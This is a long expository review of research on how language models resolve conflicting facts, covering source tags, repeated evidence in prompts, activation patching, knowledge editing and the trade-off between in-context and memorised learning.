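A cue can have this effect even if it has no meaning of its own. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They then trained Pythia-2.8B on questions about the aliases, along with definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where xyz is the alias and qwerty is a tag that stands in for a source.

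Each definition had one of two tags. If it had the reliable tag, the answers to the training questions matched the definition, so xyz was indeed a queen. If it had the unreliable tag, the answers never matched. In a second stage of training, the model received definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them. It then did better on test questions about the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag.

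The difference was small but statistically clear across 20 random seeds. The training loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had memorised both kinds about equally well. A model can therefore store two versions of a fact and still rely more on one of them when it answers questions.

A tag can outweigh the evidence about a particular alias. In a variant where the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct definitions with the unreliable one. However, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, which fits poorly with the idea of learned trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, and it did not occur when they combined the two stages of training.

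They suggest that gradient alignment causes the effect. If the gradient from a definition points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from a question about the same alias, a training step on the definition will also improve the answer to the question. In a model that had not yet trained on the new definitions, they found that the two gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. Gradient alignment could also explain Li and colleagues' results, if training on a biography from a favoured source changes the answers to neutral questions more than training on one from another source.

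In the standard setup, a probe could not recover the tag from the model's activations during a question. This counts against another possible explanation, that the model retrieves the tag when it answers.

Later work shows that labelling a document as false is a weak cue. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false claims as fact. Some of the documents opened with a warning that they were false, and some warnings specified which parts. The warnings weakened the resulting belief in egregious claims but not in more plausible ones. One difference from the alias experiment that may matter is that other training documents there confirmed or contradicted the text that followed the tags, while nothing else in the fine-tuning data here confirmed the warnings.

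Source information helps in ordinary pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, and models with between 600 million and 8 billion parameters improved. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, whereas labels for educational quality or topic made no noticeable difference. These experiments measured general performance, and did not test whether addresses change which version of a contested fact wins.

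### Conflicting sources in the prompt

Models have similar preferences when both versions are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented entities such as people, places and products. Each version was presented as a table, which removed differences in style, and attributed to an invented source. The study measured how far the attribution shifted each model's probabilities for the two answers.

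Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that documents had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset.

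Repetition was enough to overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against information from social media, the least favoured source, in three arrangements:

| Evidence against the government's version | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
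| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

All the models switched to the social media version when there were two tables, but kept their preference for the government version when there was one table with two named users. The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of people supporting the claim. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

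Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preference.

The ranking resembles the one Li and colleagues found, with newspapers above social media in both. The experiments do not show that the two rankings have the same cause, though, because one changed the style of training documents and the other changed the source named in a prompt.

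### Reading the conflict layer by layer

None of these experiments shows where in the network the two versions compete. A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each position in the text, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in two steps. First, the layer's attention heads copy information from earlier positions. Then a small network called an MLP processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

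The logit lens applies this final conversion at earlier layers. A researcher takes the residual stream after, say, layer 20, converts it as though the network ended there, and reads off the probabilities. Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction develops.

Pham and colleagues used the lens on the models they had trained on conflicting biographies of invented people. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The prompt repeats the start of the biography and stops after "University of". The name of each invented university then continues with a different token, so the probabilities for the next token are enough to identify the answer.

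GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, numbered from 0 to 47. Entropy fell at the same rate through the middle layers in the model trained on contradictions and in the comparison model. The two diverged only at layer 40, where entropy began to rise in the model trained on contradictions. The other three models also diverged in their last few layers.

Pham and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a prediction early and encounters the competing fact only near the end. But low entropy in the middle layers doesn't show that the model already favoured one of the two universities, because the top token could be something else. Pham and colleagues note that the lens is less reliable in early layers. The late rise in entropy shows where the competition becomes visible in the output, but the network could have retrieved both facts earlier.

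### Changing the answer by patching

Activation patching tests whether a component affects the answer, by replacing its output with one from a different run. Pham and colleagues' cross-model version works as follows:

1. Run the model trained on contradictions on Cavalli's prompt. Suppose it answers Ohfgrgr.
2. Run the comparison model, which trained only on the Ukopnwm biography, on the same prompt and save its activations.
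3. Run the first model again, but replace the output of one attention layer at the last position with the saved output.
4. Let the remaining layers recompute, and check whether the answer changes to Ukopnwm.

They also used standard patching, where the saved activations come from the same model's run on a different person with an undisputed link to Ukopnwm. Replacing the activations at the most effective single layer flipped the answer for 23.5% of people in GPT-2 XL, 62.6% in Qwen3-4B, 64.9% in OPT-2.7B and 72.6% in Llama-3.2-1B.

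A layer contains dozens of attention heads, which may do different things, so for each person Pham and colleagues also ranked the heads by how much they contributed to the unwanted answer. They then patched the top 30 from anywhere in the network. The table gives the flip rates for cross-model patching, including for facts about real people and events.

| Model | Best layer, invented | Best layer, real | 30 heads, invented | 30 heads, real |
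|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The most effective layer was always among the last few, and patching heads from across the network worked much better than replacing one layer. GPT-2 XL's flip rates were low partly because 30 heads is a small fraction of its 1,200. Its flip rate rose sharply when Pham and colleagues patched more heads.

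One possible reason for the lower rates on real facts is that fewer heads specialise in one of the two answers. After Pham and colleagues excluded heads that contributed strongly to both answers, on average 7 to 14 of the 30 heads remained for an invented person and 5 to 11 for a real fact. Switching off only the specialised heads flipped more answers about invented people than switching off all 30, but for real facts it flipped fewer in all four models.

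Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that help resolve conflicts regardless of the disputed fact. They selected heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases, which left between 5 and 27 per model. Patching these heads flipped at most 51.5% of answers about invented people and 29.3% of those about real facts. The result for GPT-2 XL is hard to interpret because only five of its heads qualified. The comparison is fairer for Qwen3-4B, where patching 24 shared heads flipped 51.5% of answers about invented people and patching 30 heads chosen separately for each person flipped 92.1%.

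This is evidence against an easily found set of shared heads, but one that is harder to find could still exist. Pham and colleagues think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and that the prompt determines which circuit sends the stronger signal. Research on conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory suggests something similar. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that favoured one source switched to the other after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

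The patching experiments replaced only the outputs of attention heads, although earlier research had implicated MLPs in recalling facts. They made the replacement at the position just before the answer, where late layers carry information about the next word. Patching those layers can therefore flip the answer even if earlier components had determined which fact was stronger. As a result, the experiments are stronger evidence about where the competition between facts ends than about where it begins.

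### Training a new fact over an old one

Pham and colleagues' experiments presented both versions of an invented fact in the same round of training. Often, though, a model has already learned one version before it is trained on the other. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, took 2,000 real facts and replaced each answer with a wrong one, so that the capital of Germany, for example, became Paris. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the altered facts in two phases. The model first memorised each subject and its wrong answer with a meaningless token between them, as in "Germany [X] Paris", and then trained on ordinary questions that gave the token its meaning.

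Before this training, the model knew 30% of the original facts. Wu and colleagues tested every fact afterwards with ten different prompts.

| Answers after training | Facts known before | Facts not known before |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new answer | 29.1% | 55.6% |
| Both answers | 37.2% | Not reported |
| Only the original answer | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| Neither answer | 21.4% | 37.2% |

The model gave the new answer for about 66% of the known facts, including those for which it also gave the original answer, and for 56% of the unknown ones. Prior knowledge therefore did not stop the model from learning the contradiction, but it still gave the original answer for about half of the known facts. The 7.1% in the last column is odd because, after training on wrong answers, the model gave correct ones it had not given before. Practice with the question format may have made some half-learned facts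 easier to retrieve.

The 37.2% figure for both answers could mean that some prompts produced Berlin and others Paris, which would be an unsettled or context-dependent meaning. But Wu and colleagues counted an answer as present if it appeared anywhere in 50 generated tokens, so a single response might also have contained both names. The published totals do not separate these cases.

The old answer can be much rarer with other training methods. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) measured how often an outdated answer reappeared when the question was reworded. After a single update with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, Qwen3-4B gave the old answer in 3.6% to 9.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. A method designed to suppress the old answer reduced this to between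 0.03% and 2.2%. With continual updates, the rates for the same model rose to 17.1% for LoRA and 7.7% for the new method. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' results, because they used ten prompts per fact, which gave the old answer more chances to appear.

*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) hypothesises that a model may memorise a new fact but still produce the old one when the prompt resembles its pretraining text. If so, the meaning it has learned depends on context. The paper proposes training the new fact after passages that the model itself has written about the same subject, so that the new answer becomes linked to the contexts that used to bring out the old one.

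Contradictory training can also damage a model's recall of unrelated facts. In *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), GPT-2 models learned 2,000 facts, then 1,000 new ones, and then 1,000 updates that contradicted only the new ones. Their recall of the original 2,000 facts deteriorated badly. With 100 or even 10 contradictory updates, the damage was smaller but still clear.

### Disputed facts about the real world

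Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) could not count how often each version of a real fact appears in training data, so in *DYNAMICQA* they used the editing history of Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata, as a substitute. They collected 2,500 static facts with no recorded edits, 2,495 changing facts with more than one edit, and 694 disputed facts that editors of controversial articles had changed back and forth. Pham and colleagues later drew their real-world facts from this collection.

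Marjanović and colleagues measured uncertainty with semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated how widely the model's probability was spread over the groups. Higher entropy means the answers vary more in meaning.

| Model | Static facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
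| Mistral-7B | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Llama-2 and Mistral had higher entropy, meaning less certainty, on disputed facts than on static ones, but Qwen2 did not. For facts that change, entropy was higher than for static facts in Mistral and Qwen2 and slightly lower in Llama-2. These averages therefore only partly support the paper's general conclusion that models have more internal conflict about facts that change or are disputed.

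Semantic entropy also rises when a model doesn't know the answer, and without a passage in the prompt, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and changing questions correctly. Marjanović and colleagues found that semantic entropy did not reliably track the number of edits or the popularity of the subject.

Putting a passage with an answer in the prompt gave a clearer result. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer for 78% of static facts, compared with 61% of changing facts and 64% of disputed ones. The order of the three categories was the same in the other two models. This is surprising if models learn static facts most firmly. The number of edits was the strongest predictor of resistance to the passage's answer, although all the predictors together explained only about 14% of the variation.

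Augenstein's (2025) review, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, which includes this work, concludes that the field needs better measures of conflict within a model's memory. It also cites later research by the same group, which found that passages retrieved for real fact-checking claims rarely conflicted with the model's memory, and that synthetic datasets had exaggerated the effect of such conflicts.

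## When does a model take a word's meaning from context instead of memory?

Suppose two people are called Edda Varley, one born in city A and the other in city B. Half of the documents are about one and half are about the other, and every document states the birthplace three times. A model that relies only on its weights does best by giving each city a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats per statement, or 2.08 per document. A model that also uses the document's context has the same loss on the first statement, but it can then copy the city, so its loss on the other two can fall almost to zero. Keeping both meanings of the name possible until the document states the city therefore reduces the loss by about 1.39 nats per document.

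The word's meaning here depends on an earlier statement in the same document. The statistics of a model's training data strongly affect whether it learns to use such contextual cues or falls back on what it has memorised.

### Data that teach a model to read the context

Earlier researchers had deliberately produced in-context learning by reshuffling the labels in every training sequence, so that memorising them didn't help. Large language models acquired the same ability from ordinary text. Chan and colleagues suspected that certain properties of the text caused this, and tested the idea with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people.

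Each training sequence had eight pictures of characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture whose label the model had to predict. In the basic setup, a character kept the same label throughout training. The model could store that label in its weights or, if the character had already appeared in the sequence, copy the label from there. The test of in-context learning counts only the two labels in the sequence, so guessing would score 50%. On the test of in-weights learning, guessing would be right about 1 time in 1,600.

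They first varied burstiness. In a bursty sequence, the query character appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed just by giving the most common label. The other sequences were random draws that rarely included the query character, so the model usually had to answer from memory. As the share of bursty sequences rose, models did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test.

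The number of characters had a similar effect. With 90% of sequences bursty, going from 100 characters to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Fewer exposures to each character don't fully explain this, because the model with 1,600 characters was much slower to memorise them even after the same number of exposures per character. The trend continued when Chan and colleagues rotated and flipped the pictures to make 12,800 classes, although a few pictures in this set had more than one label because some characters look the same after a flip. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of classes.

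Another experiment, the closest to the case of the two Edda Varleys, gave characters several possible labels. For each sequence, the experimenters picked one of a character's labels at random and used it throughout. The more labels a character had, the better the models became at in-context learning.

Variation in the pictures also helped, which surprised Chan and colleagues. In the simplest version, every character had a single drawing. They then added visual noise to that drawing, and finally used all 20 people's drawings. More variation made it harder both to memorise characters and to match the query to an example in the sequence, but it hampered memorising more.

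In all these experiments, one kind of learning improved at the expense of the other. Large language models can do both, and Chan and colleagues found a way to reproduce this by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution:

probability of the character with rank x ∝ 1/x^α

When the exponent α is 0, all character classes are equally common. When α is 1 and there are 12,800 classes, the ten most common account for about 29% of draws, and a class in the middle of the ranking appears a fifth as often as it would at α = 0. At α = 0, the models learned only from context. As α rose, they memorised the ten most common classes and became worse at in-context learning. Near α = 1, they did well at both. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training setup.

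The models learned to label common characters from memory and rarer ones from context. Their in-weights scores on the rarer characters stayed at chance for every exponent. But the models relied on context less than the main test suggests. When Chan and colleagues counted every possible label as an answer, not only the two in the sequence, those trained with α = 1 scored lower (though still above chance) because they often gave a label from outside the sequence.

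Whether a model learns from context also depends on its architecture. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never learned from context when trained on the same data.

### Why memorised associations slow down context reading

A transformer can copy a label from the context with an induction head, a circuit that uses attention heads in two layers. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit can copy B as the prediction for the next token.

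1. A head in the earlier layer has copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of B records that A came before it.
2. A head in the later layer searches for a position that records A as the token before it, and finds B.
3. That head copies B to the output as the prediction.

Searching the context works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. A memorised association needs no search, because the weights link a token directly to its usual partner.

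*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* analyses how memorised associations compete with an induction head in a small transformer with two attention layers. The memorised associations developed first and then held back the induction head. Once memory predicts the right token, the gradient is almost zero, so the induction head receives a useful signal only from the cases that memory gets wrong.

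The paper proves how large that remaining signal is. Let r be the share of tokens that are too rare to memorise, and let v be the share of cases in which a common token has something other than its usual partner after it:

signal for the induction head ≈ [r + (1 − r)v] × signal without memorised associations

If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens always have the same partner, the induction head receives 10% of the signal it would otherwise have had. If common tokens instead have a different partner in 20% of cases, the signal rises to 28%. The paper's example is Alan, which usually comes before Turing in computer science books but sometimes before another surname, such as Baker. Burstiness also increases the signal. In a long context that is mostly irrelevant, repeating the relevant pair b times makes the signal about b times as large.

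Chan and colleagues had varied rarity, changing labels and burstiness, among other properties, so the formulas give a possible reason why each of these three encourages in-context learning. Among other simplifications, the proofs assume that the model has already learned the associations well and that no rare token appears in more than one sequence.

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of changing meanings. The model had to identify which of two words was a noun and which was an adjective. It could memorise the category of each of 10,000 words, or infer it from the sentence, because the adjective always came straight after "is". Some words were ambiguous and could fill either role, so a model using only memory could classify them correctly only half the time.

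| Share of ambiguous words | Highest accuracy from memory alone | What the model relied on for unambiguous words |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | Memory, for almost all words |
| 10% | 95% | Memory for common words, context for rare ones |
| 50% | 75% | Context, for all words |

The last column covers only words that always had the same category, so memory would have been enough for them. Ambiguity in half of the vocabulary was therefore enough to make the model use context for the other half too.

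Anand and colleagues found that the model never learned to use the context when no words were ambiguous. This seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that in-context learning emerged in their basic setup even though the labels never changed. One difference is that memorising was much easier in the word task, where the model had to store one of two categories for each word. In Chan and colleagues' character task, the model had to recognise each character in many people's handwriting and store one of 1,600 labels for it.

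### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues continued for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could always solve the task by copying from the context. In-context learning emerged, peaked and then disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that in-context learning had disappeared.

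Making the model deeper did not prevent in-context learning from declining. More classes slowed the decline, and a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 delayed the peak and made the later decline more gradual. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never emerged. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, worked best and seemed to stop the decline over the period tested. However, the regularised models memorised little or nothing, so they didn't combine in-context learning with memorisation.

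*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) helped explain the decline using a smaller model, a two-layer transformer, and sequences with only two examples before the query. One test swapped the labels of two familiar characters. A model that uses the context should give the swapped label, while a model that relies on memory should give the usual one. The model gave the swapped label early in training but the usual one by the end.

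Even then, the model relied partly on context. It chose the correct label when that label appeared in the sequence, even next to the wrong character, but did hardly better than chance when the label was missing. It had learned to use its weights to select from the labels in the sequence, a strategy the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning.

The two strategies shared some components. During the switch, the second-layer heads stayed almost the same, while the first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. In-context learning emerged faster when both strategies worked than when only context could give the answer, because the slowly forming memory strategy was building second-layer components that both could use. But once the memory strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not emerge, even on bursty data.

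Memory eventually gained the advantage because drawings of the same character varied. To copy a label from the context, the model must match the query to a different drawing of the character, and the match is imperfect, whereas a stored label is always the same. When Singh and colleagues put the identical drawing in the context, in-context learning lasted to the end of training. After the same change, it also showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer model from the 2023 experiments. Yet variation between drawings also helps in-context learning to emerge, as Chan and colleagues found.

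Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, saw the same rise and decline in a standard 12-layer transformer. A model that applied the same block of layers several times kept more of its in-context ability, as did one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating them. Both memorised less than the standard model.

There is some evidence that models trained on ordinary text lose the ability to interpret words from context as training continues, but mostly for unfamiliar words. A person who reads "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun. Anand and colleagues tested whether models can do the same by replacing words with random embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input), so that the model had nothing stored about them. In BERT models, which learn by filling in missing words,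 a probe could recover the part of speech of these new tokens early in training, but its accuracy later fell to chance. Pythia-1.4B showed a similar decline on simple logic puzzles that contained a new token, even as it became nearly perfect on puzzles with familiar ones.

Making some tokens unfamiliar during training restored GPT-2 Large's ability to take a new token's meaning from context. Fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia text, with about 10% of the tokens replaced by random embeddings at each step, raised its accuracy on puzzles with a new token from 2% to 92.7%. Its accuracy on familiar tokens barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%.

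### What one error in a hundred does

These experiments mostly test whether a model can read the context. When the context contradicts something the model has memorised, the model also has to favour one over the other. To study how training data affect that choice, Kim, Kim and colleagues invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study, and trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on their biographies (*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, 2025).

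The experiment compared two corpora. In the Single corpus, each person in a document had one paragraph, so no fact appeared twice in the same document. In the Repeated corpus, each document covered three people, with two differently worded paragraphs about each, in random order. The model had to recall a fact from memory the first time it appeared, but could copy it from earlier in the document the second time. Because the paragraphs about the three people were mixed together, the model had to find one about the right person to copy a birthplace correctly.

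Three tests ran throughout training, all with wordings that were absent from the training data:

- Recall: the model answered questions about people from the training data, with no other text in the prompt.
- Reading: the model answered questions about new people after a prompt with a paragraph about each of three people.
- Conflict: the prompt contained altered facts about a person from the training data, and the test recorded whether the model gave the memorised answer or the altered one.

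Models trained on the Single corpus learned to recall facts but could not read them from the prompt. Models trained on the Repeated corpus learned to read facts from the prompt first and to recall them later. When the prompt contradicted a fact they had memorised, they consistently gave the answer in the prompt. Weak memory does not explain this, because without a prompt they gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.998.

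Kim and colleagues then added errors to the Repeated corpus by replacing facts in the earlier paragraph with random alternatives and leaving the later paragraph unchanged. An error rate of 1% was enough to reverse the outcome. The model still followed the prompt early in training, but it shifted to the memorised answer as its recall improved. The errors made the model rely more on its memory in a conflict, even though that memory was no stronger than before, with an average probability of 0.997 for the correct answer.

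Such a small error rate may matter because it leaves copying with a loss that recall can beat. Kim and colleagues drew each birth city from a list of 200. In the clean corpus, a model that copies the city from the earlier paragraph can reduce its loss on the city in the later one to zero, so memory can never do better. With 1% errors, the best a model can do by copying is to give the earlier city a probability of 0.99 and spread the rest over the other 199, for an average loss of about 0.11 nats. A model that recalls the city with a probability of 0.997 has a loss of only 0.003. Early in training, when the model knows nothing about individuals, relying on memory gives a loss of about 5.3 nats, so copying is far better. Recall becomes better than copying once it gives the correct city a probability above about 0.9.

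The same reasoning may explain why in-context learning faded in the handwriting experiments, although the labels in the context were never wrong. The model can't match drawings perfectly, so copying can only reduce the loss so far, and memory can eventually reduce it further. In-context learning lasted in the version where the query and the example were the same picture. The clean biographies are similar, because a person's name is the same in both paragraphs.

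As errors in the documents led the model to rely on memory, it also became worse at reading facts about new people, about whom it had memorised nothing. Its attention heads concentrated on the relevant fact in the prompt early in training, but later shifted towards the person's name in the question, as if there were something to recall. Kim and colleagues suggest that the reading circuits deteriorated because memory had made them unnecessary for most training documents.

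A Zipfian distribution of people largely prevented this. With an exponent of 1, a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, so the model kept seeing facts it had not memorised. The table gives the accuracy on new people at the end of training.

| Errors in the earlier paragraph | All people equally common | Zipfian distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
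| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Skew also made the model's behaviour in a conflict between prompt and memory depend on how common the person was. For the most common 5% of people, the model shifted from following the prompt to relying on memory as training went on. For the rarest 5%, it kept following the prompt, even in some cases where it could have recalled the right answer. Chan and colleagues found a similar split, with common items stored in the weights and rare ones left to the context.

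Kim and colleagues tried three exponents, and 1 worked best. At 0.5, reading still deteriorated, and at 2, recall failed to develop. In the handwriting experiments, by contrast, a strong skew had helped models memorise the most common characters. The results are compatible because Chan and colleagues tested the ten most common characters, while Kim and colleagues tested people picked at random, most of whom would have been very rare. The number of people also mattered. When the Repeated corpus contained 100,000 or 200,000 equally common people, the model learned to read but not to recall.

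Skew without errors did not produce a preference for memory. In a Zipfian corpus with no errors, the model gave the memorised answer about frequently mentioned people in only 19.5% of conflicts, compared with 97% when the corpus had 1% errors. When Kim and colleagues switched off the attention heads that contributed most to reading the prompt, the model trained without errors gave the memorised answer 88% of the time, so it had stored these facts but the prompt had overridden them. In the model trained with errors, doubling the output of the same kind of heads only reduced the preference for memory to 74.75%.

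### Contradictions between documents and within them

Contradictory examples had opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. Models learned to read the context when a character's label varied between sequences but stayed constant within each one, and to rely on memory when an earlier paragraph occasionally disagreed with a later one. In each case, they learned to use the source that better predicted the next statement in the document.

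For Edda Varley, the main possibilities are these:

| Pattern in the documents | Accuracy of memory on a later statement | Accuracy of copying the earlier statement | What training should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A in half of the documents, city B in the other half, never both | 50% | 100% | Reading the context |
| City A everywhere, except for an error in 1% of earlier statements | 100% | 99% | Memory, once the model has learned the fact |
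| City A or B at random in every statement | 50% | 50% | A split between the two cities |

The last row, where only frequency matching is left, is a deduction from the loss and not an experimental result.

The result in the second row also depends on where Kim and colleagues placed their errors. Inconsistency within a document favours memory only if memory usually agrees with what comes next. In their documents the later paragraph was always correct, so memory always predicted it better. But a real author who is mistaken about Varley's birthplace will probably give the same wrong city throughout a document, and copying the earlier statement then predicts the text better than remembering the truth. Consistent mistakes should therefore teach a model to follow the context, as in the first row of the table.

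*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes the choice as a gate between two predictors, one based on the weights and one on the context. In its theory, a model relies on memory for inputs on which it has enough data to predict well. It relies on context where data are scarce, as long as the training examples are varied and their contexts are useful. Further training on the scarce inputs can make the model rely on memory for them too. In the paper's experiments, making real language models memorise more information could overwrite their in-context learning.

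### Memory and context in large language models

Kim and colleagues looked for the same stages in Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They asked about the capitals of real countries, with and without a false capital in the prompt, and about invented countries whose capitals appeared only in the prompt. Pythia-6.9B learned to read capitals from the prompt before it could recall them. When the prompt gave a false capital, the model first followed the prompt and then, as training continued, gradually shifted to memory. Unlike the small models trained on uniform data with errors, it remained good at reading the capitals of invented countries from the prompt. Olmo-7B, another model with public checkpoints, developed similarly.

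These results fit the controlled experiments but don't show that the same properties of the data caused them, because nobody varied the training corpora. Larger Pythia models ended up relying more on memory. *Memory vs. Context?*, which tested 31 models on six kinds of facts, also found that larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. Of the 31 models, 17 gave it clearly more often for countries that people write about more. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B didn't show this pattern. They may have trained on so much text that they memorised facts well even about rarely mentioned countries, or the frequency measure, which came from a general text collection, may not match their training data.

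Instruction tuning can reverse the preference a model acquired in pretraining. Kim and colleagues compared Pythia-6.9B and Olmo-7B with versions further trained on Tulu, a collection of instructions and responses. The table shows how often each model answered with the capital it had memorised and how often it answered with the false one in the prompt.

| Model | Memorised answer | Answer in the prompt |
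|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B before tuning | 86.8% | 5.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B after tuning | 18.3% | 77.7% |
| Olmo-7B before tuning | 55.1% | 38.9% |
| Olmo-7B after tuning | 21.4% | 71.6% |

Other instruction data can have the opposite effect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that a model relies more on memory after fine-tuning on examples it could answer without the context. If a prompt includes a passage but the model can already answer from memory, the update strengthens that memory and does little to train the model to use the passage. The proposed remedy is to include examples in which the passage contradicts the model's memory and the correct response follows the passage.

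Instruction datasets may also contain too few examples that depend on supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found few in the three datasets it examined, and hypothesised that models trained on such data learn to give less weight to the user's text. Marking the context-dependent examples with a special token during fine-tuning improved performance on tasks that required the context.

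In *Memory vs. Context?*, post-training on average reduced the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The Reasoning versions of Ministral-3 gave memorised answers 5 points less often than the base models. These results are consistent with the effect of post-training depending on the data used, but the comparison cannot show which training examples caused the differences.

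Kim and colleagues varied the examples in a small experiment on their own models. They took a model trained on Zipfian biographies with 1% errors and trained it for another 500 steps on error-free biographies of 1,000 people. This weakened its preference for memory. In a model pretrained without errors, further training on biographies with errors strengthened the preference for memory, and higher error rates had a stronger effect. They suggest that developers could match the training data to the sources a model will use, including clean contexts for a model that will use a curated legal or medical database and some unreliable ones for a model that will search the open web.

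## How many exposures, and how varied, does a fact need?

A model usually needs repeated exposure to a fact before it can answer from memory. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, found that small models trained on web text rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. The range will differ for other models and corpora, and it applies only to prompts in a familiar wording. To answer a question in a new wording, a model often needs varied exposures as well.

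### Three phases of learning

Zucchet and colleagues tracked how a model goes from not knowing a fact to reliably recalling it. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates, and they held back 5 of these for testing each person. Each time a person came up, they generated a new biography with the sentences in shuffled order. A standard run had 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, so each person appeared about 32 times.

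The loss on the attributes went through three phases:

1. Very early, the model learned general statistics, such as which cities appear as birthplaces.
2. The loss then stopped falling at the no-knowledge baseline, the best a model can do if it knows the possible answers but nothing about individuals. Given the number of possible answers, this is about 6.8 nats per attribute.
3. Finally, the model learned which answers belonged to which person, and the loss fell below the baseline.

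The plateau in the middle grew almost in proportion to the number of people. If a single biography gives Edda Varley's birthplace as city A, birthplaces could still vary at random between documents. It takes more biographies of her to establish that the city goes with the name. If everyone appears equally often, doubling the population doubles the average wait before a person reappears, so a plateau proportional to the population means a roughly constant number of exposures per person.

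Zucchet and colleagues also considered whether the parameters get stuck where the loss is nearly flat, but they think the growth of the plateau supports the statistical explanation. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a recurrent network.

### A recall circuit forms during the plateau

Although the loss stays flat during the plateau, the network is changing. Earlier research had described how a transformer recalls a fact about a person:

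1. An early attention layer combines the parts of the name at the position of the last one.
2. The MLPs use the combined name to look up what the model has stored about that person.
3. A late attention layer copies the relevant attribute to the position where the answer is due.

Until the last step works, an error in the predicted city produces little useful gradient at the name. Most of the correction goes to irrelevant words, so the MLPs are slow to learn what to store.

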